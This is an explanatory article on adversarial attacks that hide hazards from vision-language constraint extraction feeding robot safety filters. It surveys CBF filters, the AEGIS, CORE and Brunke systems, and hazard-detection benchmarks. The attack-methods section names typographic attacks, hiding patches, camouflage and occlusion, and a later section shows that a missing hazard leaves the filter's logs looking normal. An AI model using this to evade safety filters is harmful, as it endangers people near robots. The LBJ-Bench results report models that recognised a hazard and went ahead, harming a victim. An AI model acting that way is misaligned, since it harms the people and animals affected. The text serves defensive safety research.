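# Adversarial attacks that hide hazards from vision-language constraint extraction for robots

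## How does a vision-language model tell a robot what to avoid?

In constraint extraction, a robot's software turns a camera image, and often an instruction, into a list of what the robot must avoid and how. Several research groups now use a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and answers in text, for this step. A safety filter, a separate module between the robot's controller and its motors, then keeps the robot away from whatever the VLM has listed. Anyone who can change what the camera captures may therefore be able to keep a real hazard off the list.

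Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup of water across a table. A sponge and a kitchen knife lie in the way, and a person's hand rests near the far end. A depth camera measures the distance to each visible surface, so the software can work out the size and position of all three and plan a path around them. But the measurements don't show that bumping the sponge is harmless, that bumping the knife might push it towards the hand, or that the hand needs more room than either. If the arm were carrying a knife instead of the cup, the hand would need much more room, even though the depth image of the table would be the same.

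### Why geometry is not enough

Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, distinguish physical safety, which means staying out of a set of bad physical states, from semantic safety, which covers common-sense rules such as not leaving a blanket on a space heater. They treat the two as ends of a spectrum. The knife falls somewhere between them because touching it is a collision, but how bad the collision is depends on what the object is. Some hazards involve no contact at all. Lee, Guo and Kavraki (2026), in *Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation*, describe a cup of water passing directly above a laptop. The path is free of collisions, but a spill would ruin the laptop. The same path is much less risky if there is a shelf between the cup and the laptop.

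In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often a robot arm still breaks safety constraints under a purely geometric filter, which guards only against collisions. People steered a real arm by remote control through three table scenes while it held various objects or nothing, for 40 trajectories per method. With a cup of water near some books, the arm broke at least one constraint in about 70% of time steps with no filter and about 65% with the geometric filter. With a dry sponge in the same scene, the geometric filter reduced violations to zero. In another scene, with balloons and a paper towel, it happened to prevent violations with the cup of water too.

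The same pattern is starker in mobile robots. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) sent simulated robots towards places they should not enter, such as the area behind a line of traffic cones. A filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none of the unsafe runs, while one that took its rules from a VLM prevented 93.3%. The first result is partly due to the researchers choosing scenarios in which obstacle avoidance would not suffice.

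A robot arm that had to keep away from every object could never pick up a cup. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *VLSA* that conventional barriers treat all objects alike and so may block the ones the task needs. A designer can exempt the target and treat the rest of the scene as an obstacle. The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) also does not need object names. It uses depth and occupancy data, and counts an object as part of the robot once the gripper holds it. Designs like these can prevent collisions, but they give a person's hand no more room than they give a sponge.

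### Policies, filters and barriers

The robot's movements often come from a vision-language-action model (VLA), which generates them directly from camera images and an instruction. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes VLAs as extensions of pretrained VLMs that generate low-level actions. In Hu and colleagues' set-up, each action specifies how fast the gripper moves in each direction, how fast it turns, and whether it opens or closes. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that a VLA learns from demonstrations and has no input that represents free space.

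A robot can therefore complete its task and still disturb its surroundings. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) reports that in simulations with a moving hazard, a widely used VLA called π0.5 completed its task in 63% of episodes and disturbed the hazard in 66%.

A safety filter checks each proposed action, called the nominal action, and changes it as little as possible to keep the robot safe. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides the filter into a monitor that checks whether the nominal action preserves safety, a fallback policy that can keep the robot safe, and a rule for intervening. The simplest rule switches to the fallback when the robot reaches the edge of the safe region, which can make the motion jerky if the nominal actions keep pushing the robot towards that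 edge. Filters based on a control barrier function (CBF) make graded corrections instead.

A CBF is a function h of the robot's state that is zero or positive where the robot is safe and negative where it is not. In the table scene the designer first draws a keep-out region, the volume around a hazard that the filter does not let the robot enter. The value of h can then simply be the distance from the gripper to the surface of that region, with a minus sign inside it. At every control step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

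u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_nom‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

u_nom is the nominal action, and dh/dt is the rate at which h would change if the robot carried out u. The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. The filter picks the action closest to u_nom among those that keep h from falling faster than a set limit, which tightens as the robot nears the hazard.

Hu and colleagues set α(h) = 10h. The gap may then shrink by at most 50 centimetres per second when the gripper is 5 centimetres from the keep-out region, by at most 10 centimetres per second at 1 centimetre, and not at all at the surface. If noise or a modelling error carries the gripper inside, h turns negative, the right-hand side turns positive, and the only permitted actions are those that bring the gripper back out. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) explains why the condition takes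 this form. Earlier versions in effect required that h never decrease, which is stricter than necessary for safety because it forbids even a slow approach from far away.

With a single hazard and no limits on the action, the answer has a closed form. For the systems that Ames and colleagues consider, dh/dt is linear in the action and can be written a + b·u, where a and b depend on the robot's current state. Let c = a + b·u_nom + α(h). If c is zero or more, the nominal action already meets the condition and goes through unchanged. If c is negative, the filter outputs

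u_safe = u_nom − (c / ‖b‖²) b

The correction points along b, the direction of action that raises h fastest. If the filter controls the gripper's velocity directly, it slows the gripper's approach to the knife and does not change its sideways motion.

Ames and colleagues prove that if h is a valid CBF and the robot starts in the safe set, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the inequality keeps it there. The theorem takes h as given, so before the filter can keep the robot away from a knife, another part of the system has to detect the knife, identify it as a hazard and define its shape. In older work, an engineer did this by hand.

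### Labels first, rules second

Brunke and colleagues split the job between a vision stage that names objects and a language stage that writes the rules. Their robot, a Franka arm, starts with 50 to 200 colour-and-depth images of a scene, taken from known camera positions. A segmentation model cuts each image into regions, ideally one per object. CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, converts each region into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the region's appearance. The software then merges regions from different views when their geometry and embeddings match. Each object ends up with one embedding and one point cloud, a set of 3D points on its surface.

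The name comes from a comparison. CLIP can also embed text, so the software embeds the category names of ScanNet200, a dataset of indoor scenes, and computes the cosine similarity between the object's embedding f and each name's embedding t:

similarity = f·t / (‖f‖ ‖t‖)

The object gets the name with the highest score. As Brunke and colleagues describe this rule, every object gets a name, even if its best match is weak.

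Next, GPT-4o, a large language model, receives a short description of the scene, the name of the object in the gripper and the name of one object on the table. It works from these words and not from the object's image, so a knife that has picked up the label of something harmless also gets the harmless object's rules. The answers fall into three groups:

- Spatial constraints pair an object with a forbidden relation. For a cup of water and a laptop the model returns "laptop, above". The system supports 12 relations, among them "under" and "around".
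- Behavioural constraints say whether the arm should be cautious near the object.
- A pose constraint says whether the gripper may rotate freely. With a full cup it may not.

Brunke and colleagues tested this language step against a set of more than 50 correct constraints. When they requested all the constraints at once, the model found 78% of the correct ones, and only 29% of those it returned were right. Asking a separate question for each object and relation raised those figures to 99% and 60%. The second method rarely missed a needed constraint but returned many unnecessary ones, which is the safer kind of error. However, they tuned the prompt on their validation data, and the test scored only the constraints, not the labels that the vision stage supplies.

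The software then turns each answer into mathematics. For "laptop, above", it copies the laptop's point cloud, lifts the copy beyond the arm's reach and fits a smooth closed surface around both, which produces a column over the laptop that the gripper must not enter. "Caution" changes α. In one demonstration, α(h) was h² normally and h²/4 under caution, so at any given h the arm could approach only a quarter as fast. The rotation rule is a penalty in the quantity that the filter minimises, so it is a strong preference rather than a hard limit.

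The software builds collision constraints independently of the language model's answers, by fitting surfaces to the objects' point clouds. It also adds spheres along the arm so that the arm does not hit itself. All of these conditions go into one optimisation, which the robot solves 45 times a second. In the table scene, the knife would have a collision constraint because it takes up space, but any extra margin or caution would depend on its name.

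Brunke and colleagues recorded no violations in any trajectory with the full filter running. They counted violations of the constraints their own system had generated, so the result is good evidence that the filter enforces those constraints but weaker evidence that the constraints were complete.

### One name, one ellipsoid

AEGIS, the system of Hu and colleagues, adds a filter to an existing vision-language-action (VLA) model without retraining it. A VLM (GLM-4.5V in their experiments) receives the task instruction and one colour image, and must name the single most critical obstacle that is not part of the robot. It describes the obstacle by colour and type, preferably using an entry from a predefined list. A typical answer is "red milk carton".

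That phrase goes to Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, which finds objects in an image from a free-text name instead of recognising only a fixed set of classes as older detectors do. Grounding DINO proposes one or more boxes, each with a confidence score, and AEGIS keeps only the highest-scoring box.

Depth data then place the contents of the box in space. For a pixel at image coordinates (u, v) with measured depth d, the software computes

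P = T · (d · K⁻¹ · [u, v, 1]ᵀ)

where K describes the camera's lens and sensor and T converts from the camera's frame of reference to the room's. A second depth camera behind the scene fills in surfaces that the main one cannot see. The software drops points outside the workspace, discards the 20% that lie farthest from the centre and keeps the largest remaining cluster. Around that cluster it fits the smallest ellipsoid that contains every point, and this ellipsoid is the keep-out region.

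A second ellipsoid encloses the gripper. To obtain h, AEGIS places a flat plane against the gripper's ellipsoid and measures the signed distance from the plane to the obstacle's ellipsoid. If that distance is positive, the plane separates the two shapes and they cannot overlap. As the gripper moves, the controller shifts the plane so that the measured gap doesn't underestimate the true gap more than necessary. The optimisation described above then uses h, taking about a third of a millisecond per step. Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper then cannot hit the obstacle, provided that every earlier step was accurate.

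Unlike the system of Brunke and colleagues, AEGIS has no separate layer of collision constraints for objects on the table that the VLM does not choose. This matters to anyone trying to hide a hazard, because when a knife and a hand are both in view, the VLM has to choose one of them, and the other gets no ellipsoid.

That single answer matters more when a system relies on it for a whole episode. Agarwal and Raghunathan's system reuses the AEGIS chain of naming, detection and ellipsoid, and runs it once, at the start of an episode. A tracker then follows small image patches from frame to frame and moves the ellipsoid's centre with the object. The system extends protection from the gripper to the wrist and forearm, but it protects only the object the VLM named at the start.

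### Rules from the scene, rules from a person

In CORE, the system of Ravichandran and colleagues, the VLM writes a set of short rules rather than a single name. The rules follow a fixed grammar with four operators: on, near, around and between. In a corridor with a wet-floor sign, the VLM should produce a rule that marks the area around the sign as unsafe. A segmentation model finds the sign's pixels, and the software widens that patch and projects it onto a grid of the floor. The software counts how often the robot has observed each cell as safe and as unsafe, then applies a threshold to the safe share to classify the cell. The distance to the edge of the safe area serves as h. The VLM reads new images as the robot moves, so it may still catch a hazard it missed earlier. The version the team chose took about four seconds per answer. CORE can also mark empty floor as unsafe, such as the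 gap between two cones.

*From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) presents a navigation filter in which a person names the hazard, for example by telling a wheeled robot not to go under the standing desk. GPT-4o converts the sentence into a template with fields for the type of rule, the object, a buffer distance and limits on speed and turning. In 60 trials, it filled in the template correctly 52 times and asked for clarification the other eight times. Two segmentation methods then look for the object in the camera image. One accepts any object name but draws rough outlines, while the other draws good outlines but doesn't name what it finds. The software keeps the regions on which the two methods sufficiently agree.

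Feng and colleagues' filter relies on simulation rather than a CBF. It runs 50 candidate control sequences at a time, scores each by its smallest safety margin along the way, and overrides the nominal action when that action's predicted margin gets too small. In simulated runs with instructions to keep a distance from cars or chairs, the robot always obeyed with this filter and never with one that used geometry alone. This design removes the step in which a model judges from a picture what is dangerous, but the segmentation still has to find the object.

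Other researchers change the form of the constraint. Lee and colleagues have a foundation model rate the risk of holding one object near another in each of six directions, and feed the ratings to the motion planner as a penalty. A high enough penalty keeps the arm away in practice, but the planner can still trade it against other aims. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) explores whether a single learned filter can accept many constraints in ordinary language.

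### Manipulating what the camera sees

An adversarial manipulation is a deliberate change to a model's input that makes the model produce a wrong output. Sinha and colleagues list such attacks among the risks of general-purpose robots and give the example of an intruder who edits caution signs out of the camera images before they reach the model. This attack requires access to the robot's data, but others require only access to the room or to an object that will end up in it.

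Hazard suppression is a manipulation that leaves a real hazard with no keep-out region, or with one that is too small or of the wrong kind. Four kinds of change to a scene might achieve it. In a typographic attack, printed or handwritten words can change how a model identifies an object or acts on it. A hiding patch is a printed pattern that an attacker computes to make a detector miss an object. Camouflage spreads a misleading colour or texture over the object's surface or a person's clothes. The simplest method is to cover some or all of the hazard, such as by putting a cloth over a knife or a box in front of a hand, which requires no knowledge of the model.

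## What happens to the safety filter when a hazard goes missing?

If the VLM leaves a knife off its list, the safety filter still works as designed, but it solves its optimisation problem with one fewer inequality. If the knife would have been the only hazard listed, no inequality remains. The filter chooses the permitted action closest to the nominal action, so it then returns the nominal action itself. Hu and colleagues present this as an advantage of AEGIS because the VLA's action goes to the arm unchanged when AEGIS identifies no risk, so the filter doesn't degrade normal performance.

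The filter's log doesn't show that a hazard is missing either. Suppose the log records h, the solver's status and the size of each correction. With the knife missing, there is no h to record, the solver succeeds at every step, and every correction is zero, just as if the arm were crossing an empty table. As *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* (2025) notes, classical CBF filters "implicitly assume full perception of the environment".

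### A worked example

Suppose a gripper moves in a straight line towards a knife, and d is the distance between them in metres. The designer wants a margin of 0.10 m, so h = d − 0.10. The policy keeps proposing 0.2 m/s, the speed that corresponds to a command of 1 in AEGIS's model of the arm. The filter uses α(h) = 10h, as AEGIS does. Approaching at speed v makes h fall at rate v, so the CBF condition becomes

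v ≤ 10(d − 0.10)

Far from the knife this limit is well above 0.2 m/s and has no effect. At d = 0.12 m it equals 0.2 m/s, and from there on the filter slows the arm. At 0.11 m it allows 0.10 m/s. If the policy keeps pushing forward, the arm moves at exactly the permitted speed, and

h(t) = 0.02 · e^(−10t)

where t is the time in seconds since the gripper passed 0.12 m. After half a second h is about 0.1 mm, and it never reaches zero. A real controller works in steps rather than continuously. At 20 steps a second, the rate AEGIS uses, the remaining gap halves at each step, so it still never closes.

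Without the constraint, the arm covers the remaining 0.11 m in 0.55 seconds, or 11 control steps, and hits the knife at 0.2 m/s.

Hazard suppression can also be partial. Suppose the software still builds a keep-out region but estimates the margin as 0.04 m. The filter now enforces v ≤ 10(d − 0.04), which has no effect until d = 0.06 m. The gripper crosses the intended boundary at full speed, starts to slow 4 cm later and creeps towards 0.04 m. By then the true h is close to −0.06, while the logged h has stayed positive throughout. These are the gripper's speeds in the three cases:

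| Distance to the knife | Correct margin (0.10 m) | Estimated margin (0.04 m) | No constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.12 m | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.11 m | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.10 m | never gets there | 0.20 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.05 m | never gets there | 0.10 m/s | 0.20 m/s |
| Contact | never gets there | never gets there | 0.20 m/s |

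An error in the hazard's position has the same effect as an error in the margin. If the software places the knife's surface 6 cm farther from the gripper than it really is, the gripper again stops about 4 cm away. If the error exceeds 10 cm, the gripper touches the knife. AEGIS tolerates less error because its h is the gap between the two ellipsoids, with no added margin. An ellipsoid around a box bulges beyond the flat faces, which leaves some room there but none at the corners.

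Finding the hazard late may not help much. Suppose the knife enters the list when the gripper is already 5 cm away. Then h = −0.05, and the condition requires a retreat at 0.5 m/s or more. An arm limited to 0.2 m/s cannot retreat that fast, so the optimisation problem has no solution. The designer decides what the filter does in that case. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* makes an emergency stop when it finds no safe action.

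### What the proof assumes

To prove that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle, Hu and colleagues first consider the ellipsoids around them. Their h is a valid CBF for the two ellipsoids, the arm starts with h above zero, and the solver enforces the condition on dh/dt at every moment. By Nagumo's theorem, a standard result about sets that a system cannot leave, h then stays at or above zero, so the ellipsoids never overlap. The real gripper and obstacle lie inside their ellipsoids, so they cannot touch either.

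The theorem assumes "accurate safety assessment", precise filtering of the depth points and a complete representation of the obstacle. The last step of the proof depends on these premises, and hazard suppression makes them false. The rest of the argument still holds, so the gripper avoids whatever ellipsoid the software has built. If the VLM named the milk carton instead of the knife, the gripper would be guaranteed to avoid the carton but not the knife.

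The same gap affects the plot of h that Hu and colleagues offer as evidence for the filter. In the plot, h falls as the arm approaches an obstacle but stays positive. This is good evidence that the solver enforces its constraint. But the software computes h from the estimated ellipsoid, so the curve could look just as good if the ellipsoid were around the wrong object.

*ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes measurement-robust CBFs as filters that provide safety under static, bounded perception errors. But a bound on the error in a knife's position does not cover a knife that is missing from the list.

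Ravichandran and colleagues account for failed detections in the safety guarantee for their system, CORE, separately from errors in the robot's estimated state. They model the probability of detecting an unsafe region from one new observation as a function of where the region lies relative to the robot. If the robot gathers enough observations as it moves, the guarantee limits the chance that it ever enters an unsafe region. Misses tend to repeat, because a region that is hard to detect in one image is likely to be hard to detect in the next. The team therefore assumes a lower detection probability than it measured, and reserves part of the allowed risk for scenes in which the VLM cannot detect the hazard at all.

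They allowed a total risk of 10%, set aside a third of it in this way, and obtained a guarantee that 90% of trajectories stay safe. They calibrated it on images from their own experiments, with no attacker. An attacker who can arrange the scene may be able to make every run one of the hard cases, and the theorem gives no guarantee for those.

### Where a hazard can get lost

A hazard can be lost at several points before the filter starts its calculation. The VLM may fail to name it or misname it. The software may put the keep-out region in the wrong place, make it too small, or attach the wrong rule to it.

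Ravichandran and colleagues sorted CORE's failures by where they arose. In 60 simulated runs, 3.3% failed because the system lacked the right safety rules and 1.7% because the software did not place the rules correctly in the scene. In 30 runs on a real four-legged robot, the shares were 3.9% and 9.0%. No run in either set failed because the filter did not enforce a correctly placed rule. With so few runs, the absence of enforcement failures matters more than the exact percentages.

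The simplest case is a hazard that the system never names. AEGIS names only one hazard by design. CORE can name several and queries its VLM repeatedly, but an answer can come too late. In the simulated runs that failed because the right constraints were missing, the VLM missed them at key moments and supplied them only after the robot could no longer use them. CORE also discards measurements closer than 3 metres, where nearby obstacles block the view, and beyond 7 metres, where its depth estimates get worse. A robot moving at half a metre per second would cross the 4 metres between those limits in 8 seconds. The VLM takes about 4.4 seconds per answer, so it would have one or two chances to detect a hazard there.

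The damage from a wrong name depends on the system. AEGIS uses the name only as a search phrase for the detector. If the VLM calls the knife a metal ruler and the detector still draws its box around the knife, the ellipsoid is the same, because its shape comes from depth data. The protection fails if the phrase leads the detector to another object. In the system of Brunke and colleagues, a wrong name leads to the wrong rules even when the software locates the object perfectly. They ask the language model about each pair of objects several times and take the majority answer. This reduces random errors, but every repetition uses the same label, so the vote cannot correct a wrong label.

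*Your Model Already Knows* measures how much a safety filter helps when its constraint region is misplaced. Its baseline filter imitates the AEGIS design but takes the obstacle's true position from the simulator at the start of each episode and never updates it. In one set of tests, the obstacle then moved for 1.5 seconds and stopped. Across four groups of tasks, the arm collided in an average of 71% of episodes with this filter and 76% with none. In the Goal group, the figures were 90.5% and 90.0%. The filter enforced its constraint correctly, but around the obstacle's original position. An attack that shifts the region in a static scene might have a similar effect, though the experiment tested a moving obstacle, not an attack.

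The region can also be in the right place but too small. AEGIS discards outlying depth points, which may include the tip of a knife or the fingers of an outstretched hand. The ellipsoid's bulge may make up for some of the loss. Hu and colleagues list this filtering among the causes of the remaining collisions, so the shape can be too small even without an attacker.

Finally, the filter may apply the wrong rule to the region. The caution setting in Brunke and colleagues' system also applies to ordinary collision constraints, so even if a mislabelled object keeps its shape and position in the filter, the robot can approach it faster than it should.

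### What each system loses

Suppose the vision stage in Brunke and colleagues' system mistakes a laptop for something that water cannot damage. The safety filter then no longer blocks the column of space above the laptop, so the arm may carry a cup of water through it and might spill water on the laptop. The arm should still avoid hitting the laptop, because the collision constraint does not depend on the object's label.

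The experiments on the real arm give a rough measure of this remaining protection. In a scene with a laptop and books, an arm holding a cup of water broke at least one constraint in 59.4% of time steps without a filter and in 41.9% with only the collision constraints. When the arm held a lit candle near balloons and a paper towel, the collision constraints made almost no difference (49.9% against 50.3%). With a knife in that scene, they reduced violations from 49.1% to 30.9%. Brunke and colleagues removed all the semantic constraints at once, whereas one wrong label would remove only the rules for one object, so these figures are closer to an upper estimate of the effect of a single mislabelling.

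AEGIS sets no constraint for an obstacle it does not name, so the safety filter does nothing to prevent a collision with it. The policy may still steer around the obstacle if it learned to do so in training.

CORE falls between the two. Ravichandran and colleagues define the safe part of an image as the surfaces the VLM marks as safe, minus the regions it marks as unsafe. If the VLM marks the floor as safe and overlooks a wet-floor sign, the sign's pixels stay outside the safe area because they are not floor, but the floor around the sign counts as safe. If the VLM overlooks a line of cones, the robot would avoid each cone but could drive through the gaps.

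| System | Constraint lost if the VLM or vision stage misses the hazard's meaning | Constraint that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Brunke and colleagues | Zones such as "above the laptop", caution, limits on rotation | Collision constraint from depth points |
| AEGIS (Hu and colleagues) | The only keep-out region, if the VLM names another object | None for the missed object |
| CORE (Ravichandran and colleagues) | Buffers around hazards and barriers between them | The object's own outline, if the software does not take it for floor |

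To make the arm in Brunke and colleagues' system hit a sharp or fragile object that it must not touch, such as a knife, an attacker would also have to corrupt the depth points or the way the software groups them into objects. With AEGIS, changing one phrase in the VLM's answer may be enough.

### How often AEGIS still collides

To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark. They took 16 tasks from LIBERO, an existing set of manipulation tasks, and added everyday objects as obstacles. Each task has one version with an obstacle near the target object and one with an obstacle in the arm's path. Each of the resulting 32 scenarios has 50 episodes, for a total of 1,600.

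With AEGIS, the arm avoided collisions in 77.9% of episodes when it could move but not rotate the gripper, and in 68.9% with the full range of actions. The unfiltered π0.5 policy avoided them in 18.7% and 17.1%. If an attack stopped AEGIS from building any ellipsoid, the arm would follow the unfiltered policy, so collisions in the movement-only setting should rise from about 22% of episodes to about 81%. This estimate is calculated from the unfiltered results, not measured in an attack, and it applies to scenes that the researchers designed to make the policy likely to collide.

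Park, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured somewhat lower collision avoidance for AEGIS in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, at 64.7% compared with 68.9%. They ran only 10 episodes per task, a much smaller sample, so chance could explain the difference.

AEGIS still has collisions despite the theorem, and Hu and colleagues mainly blame the steps before the safety filter: the VLM identifies the wrong obstacle, the software puts it in the wrong place, or the filtering of depth points makes the modeled obstacle too small. An attacker would try to cause these same failures, which here happen by accident. Hu and colleagues also note that AEGIS constrains only the gripper, so other parts of the arm can hit things.

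Two experiments suggest that the second reason may matter more than this account implies. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (English, Zheng and Ewetz, 2026) took the obstacles' positions directly from the simulator and applied CBF conditions to a sequence of ten planned actions instead of one. The arm still collided in about 17% of SafeLIBERO episodes. The AEGIS-style baseline in *Your Model Already Knows* also had the true obstacle, and it collided in 4% to 36% of episodes in static scenes, depending on the task group and the obstacle's position. Both methods leave the forearm and elbow unprotected.

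The results for individual tasks suggest a mixture of causes. English and colleagues report that in one object-moving task, AEGIS avoided collisions in only 32% of episodes when the obstacle was near the target, but in every episode when it was across the path. Their own method, which used known positions, had no collisions with the obstacle near the target, so AEGIS's low rate there looks like a perception failure that recurs in that arrangement. In a second task, moving a bowl, both methods collided in roughly half of the episodes, so knowing the obstacle's position did not help. In a third, the method with known positions avoided collisions in 46% of episodes, compared with 78% for AEGIS. English and colleagues suggest this may be because their simplified shapes left too little clearance.

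These comparisons are rough because the methods differ in more than their source of obstacle positions, and the researchers count collisions differently. English and colleagues infer them from where objects end up, while *Your Model Already Knows* counts any contact with an obstacle. The comparisons still give a reason for caution in judging an attack, since a collision in SafeLIBERO doesn't prove that the filter lacked a constraint. An experiment on hazard suppression would therefore need to check the ellipsoid as well as the outcome.

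### Why a miss costs more than a false alarm

In the worked example, a miss lets the gripper hit a blade at 0.2 m/s. If the software instead builds a keep-out region around a knife that isn't there, the gripper slows down and stops 10 cm from an empty spot. The robot may fail its task, but someone can notice the problem and restart it. Ravichandran and colleagues report false alarms of this kind in CORE, where noise in the depth data created ghost obstacles that kept the robot from completing safe tasks.

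The best measurements of the difference come from cars. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl, 2025) simulated emergency braking and adaptive cruise control in a car that detects obstacles with a laser scanner. The simulation altered the detector's output to reproduce the errors that physical attacks cause. When the vehicle ahead vanished from the output for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the car crashed in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the returning vehicle as a new object and began to brake 0.6 seconds late on average. Without injected errors, the car never crashed on the highway.

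Phantom obstacles triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of highway runs. None caused a collision, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the gap to another vehicle fell below 1.2 seconds, which raised the risk of a rear-end crash. Errors in estimated distance had the same lopsided effect. Braking came half a second late when the software overestimated distances by 20%, while underestimates made the car brake more often and drive more slowly. Ganiuly and colleagues conclude that the controllers worked to their specifications throughout. The crash rates don't apply to a robot arm, which moves far more slowly than a car on a highway, but in both cases a correct controller acts on a false list of obstacles.

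A simple calculation shows how unequal costs should affect the design. Let p be the probability that an object is a hazard, C_miss the cost of leaving a real hazard unprotected, and C_false the cost of protecting a harmless object. Leaving out the keep-out region costs p · C_miss on average, and building it costs (1 − p) · C_false. Building it is the cheaper choice whenever

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

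If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the software should build the region for any object with more than a 1% chance of being a hazard. Neither AEGIS nor CORE follows this rule. AEGIS protects only the most critical obstacle, however likely the other candidates are to be dangerous. CORE treats a patch of floor as safe if at least half of its observations of the patch were safe, which is the right threshold only if the two errors are equally bad. The prompting method that Brunke and colleagues chose comes closer because it errs towards unnecessary constraints.

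False alarms can still make a robot useless if there are too many of them, and they can also create risks. Hu and colleagues observed that AEGIS sometimes pushed the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusually high above the table, and that the policy could then behave erratically and fail to recover. An unnecessary keep-out region could have the same effect, or it could turn the arm away from an empty spot and towards a hazard that is missing from the list.

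## How often are hazards missed with no attacker, or when they are partly covered?

Hu and colleagues attributed some of AEGIS's remaining collisions to the VLM naming the wrong obstacle in ordinary scenes. An experiment on hazard suppression therefore needs to measure the miss rate both with and without the attack. For example, suppose a VLM misses 40 of 100 hazards in untouched scenes and 55 under attack. If the attack doesn't reveal any of the 40 that the model had missed, it has hidden 15 of the 60 hazards the model would otherwise have found, or a quarter.

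In recent benchmarks, the miss rate without an attack ranges from 1% to 100%. Much of that spread comes from differences between the benchmarks' tasks.

### Judging a risk and acting on it

The newest figures come from LBJ-Bench, a simulated benchmark that Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present in *Look Before You Jump In*. It has 91 hazardous tabletop scenes and 12 harmless ones. In one hazardous scene, a cat sits in the path of a microwave door that the robot is told to close. In another, the robot is told to put a tissue box on a lit burner. The main camera shows every hazard from the start, so a blocked view cannot explain a miss. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the right response is to refuse.

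Twelve VLMs controlled the arm by choosing from a set of simple motion commands. In a separate test, each model received the same image and instruction and answered yes or no to whether carrying out the instruction would pose a safety risk. Ten of the twelve answered yes for more than 87% of the hazardous instructions. When the same models controlled the robot, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of episodes. These are the results for six of the models:

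| Model | Judged risky when asked | Refused when in control | Caused harm when in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 72.2% | 26.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87.9% | 72.2% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 89.0% | 56.8% | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 77.7% | 10.6% | 54.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95.6% | 12.8% | 63.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 87.5% | 7.0% | 67.4% |

In the remaining episodes, the models failed at the task for other reasons. These figures come from reworded instructions, some of which replace an object's name with a vague description or add an everyday excuse for the request. Across all twelve models, 37.4% of episodes with reworded instructions ended in harm, compared with 37.5% with the original wording, so the figures can still serve as a baseline for the case with no attacker.

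Chang and colleagues also sorted the harmful episodes by the short notes the models wrote after each action. In 48.7%, the notes never mentioned the victim or never treated the source of danger as a hazard. In another 26.2%, the notes mentioned the victim or hazard but gave no sign that the model recognised a danger, for example by using a baby as a landmark for where to put something down. In 16.3%, the model identified the danger in its notes but went ahead anyway. Only 8.7% involved a perceptual mistake, such as taking a lit stove to be off. The models wrote each note after choosing the action, so a note that omits the hazard does not prove that the model failed to register it.

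When no living being was in danger, the notes left out the victim or hazard in 70.0% of harmful episodes, compared with 15% to 17% when the victim was a baby or a kitten. A fragile vase may therefore be easier to overlook than a person, even when no one tries to hide it.

These results support the decision in AEGIS and CORE to ask about hazards in a separate query. GPT-6 Luna judged nearly all the instructions risky when asked only about risk, but caused harm in most episodes when it also had a task to complete. Directing a model's attention to what might get hurt seems to matter more than having it reason before acting. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings lowered the harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%, while having them write out their reasoning first barely changed it (41.0% with it, 39.5% without).

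But a yes-or-no question is much easier than constraint extraction. The model already had the instruction, and in 27 of the 91 scenes the original instruction stated the harm. A "yes" also doesn't give the filter a specific object to avoid. And because Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous instructions, a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

Recognising a hazard also does not ensure that the robot avoids it. In the microwave scene, GPT-6 Astra planned to keep clear of the cat and still hit it. A keep-out region would enforce a distance from the cat, but AEGIS measures that distance from the gripper, and here the danger comes from the door that the gripper pushes.

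### Finding every hazard in a room

*HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) sets a task closer to constraint extraction. A VLM has at most 20 steps to move through a simulated home, choose where to look and report the hazards it finds. The 1,000 tasks contain 3,000 hazards in total, with one to five in each task. Examples include paper next to a lit stove and a kitchen knife within a child's reach. A report counts as correct only if it gives the right type of hazard and the right objects.

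Recall is the share of real hazards that the model reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

The best commercial model, Seed-2.0-Pro, had an F1 of 34.7%, with a recall of 29.9% and a precision of 41.4%. A single human inspector, tested on only 50 tasks, scored 98.0%. Most models had far higher precision than recall. GLM-5V-Turbo was right in 58.9% of its reports but found only 17.8% of the hazards. GPT-5.5 was an exception, with both figures close to 31%. In the child-safety category, which includes the knives, no model without extra training found more than 17.7% of the hazards.

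Some of these misses came from poor searching. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, so parts of the room may never have come into view. A robot arm with a fixed camera over a table does not have to search this way, so its miss rate could be lower.

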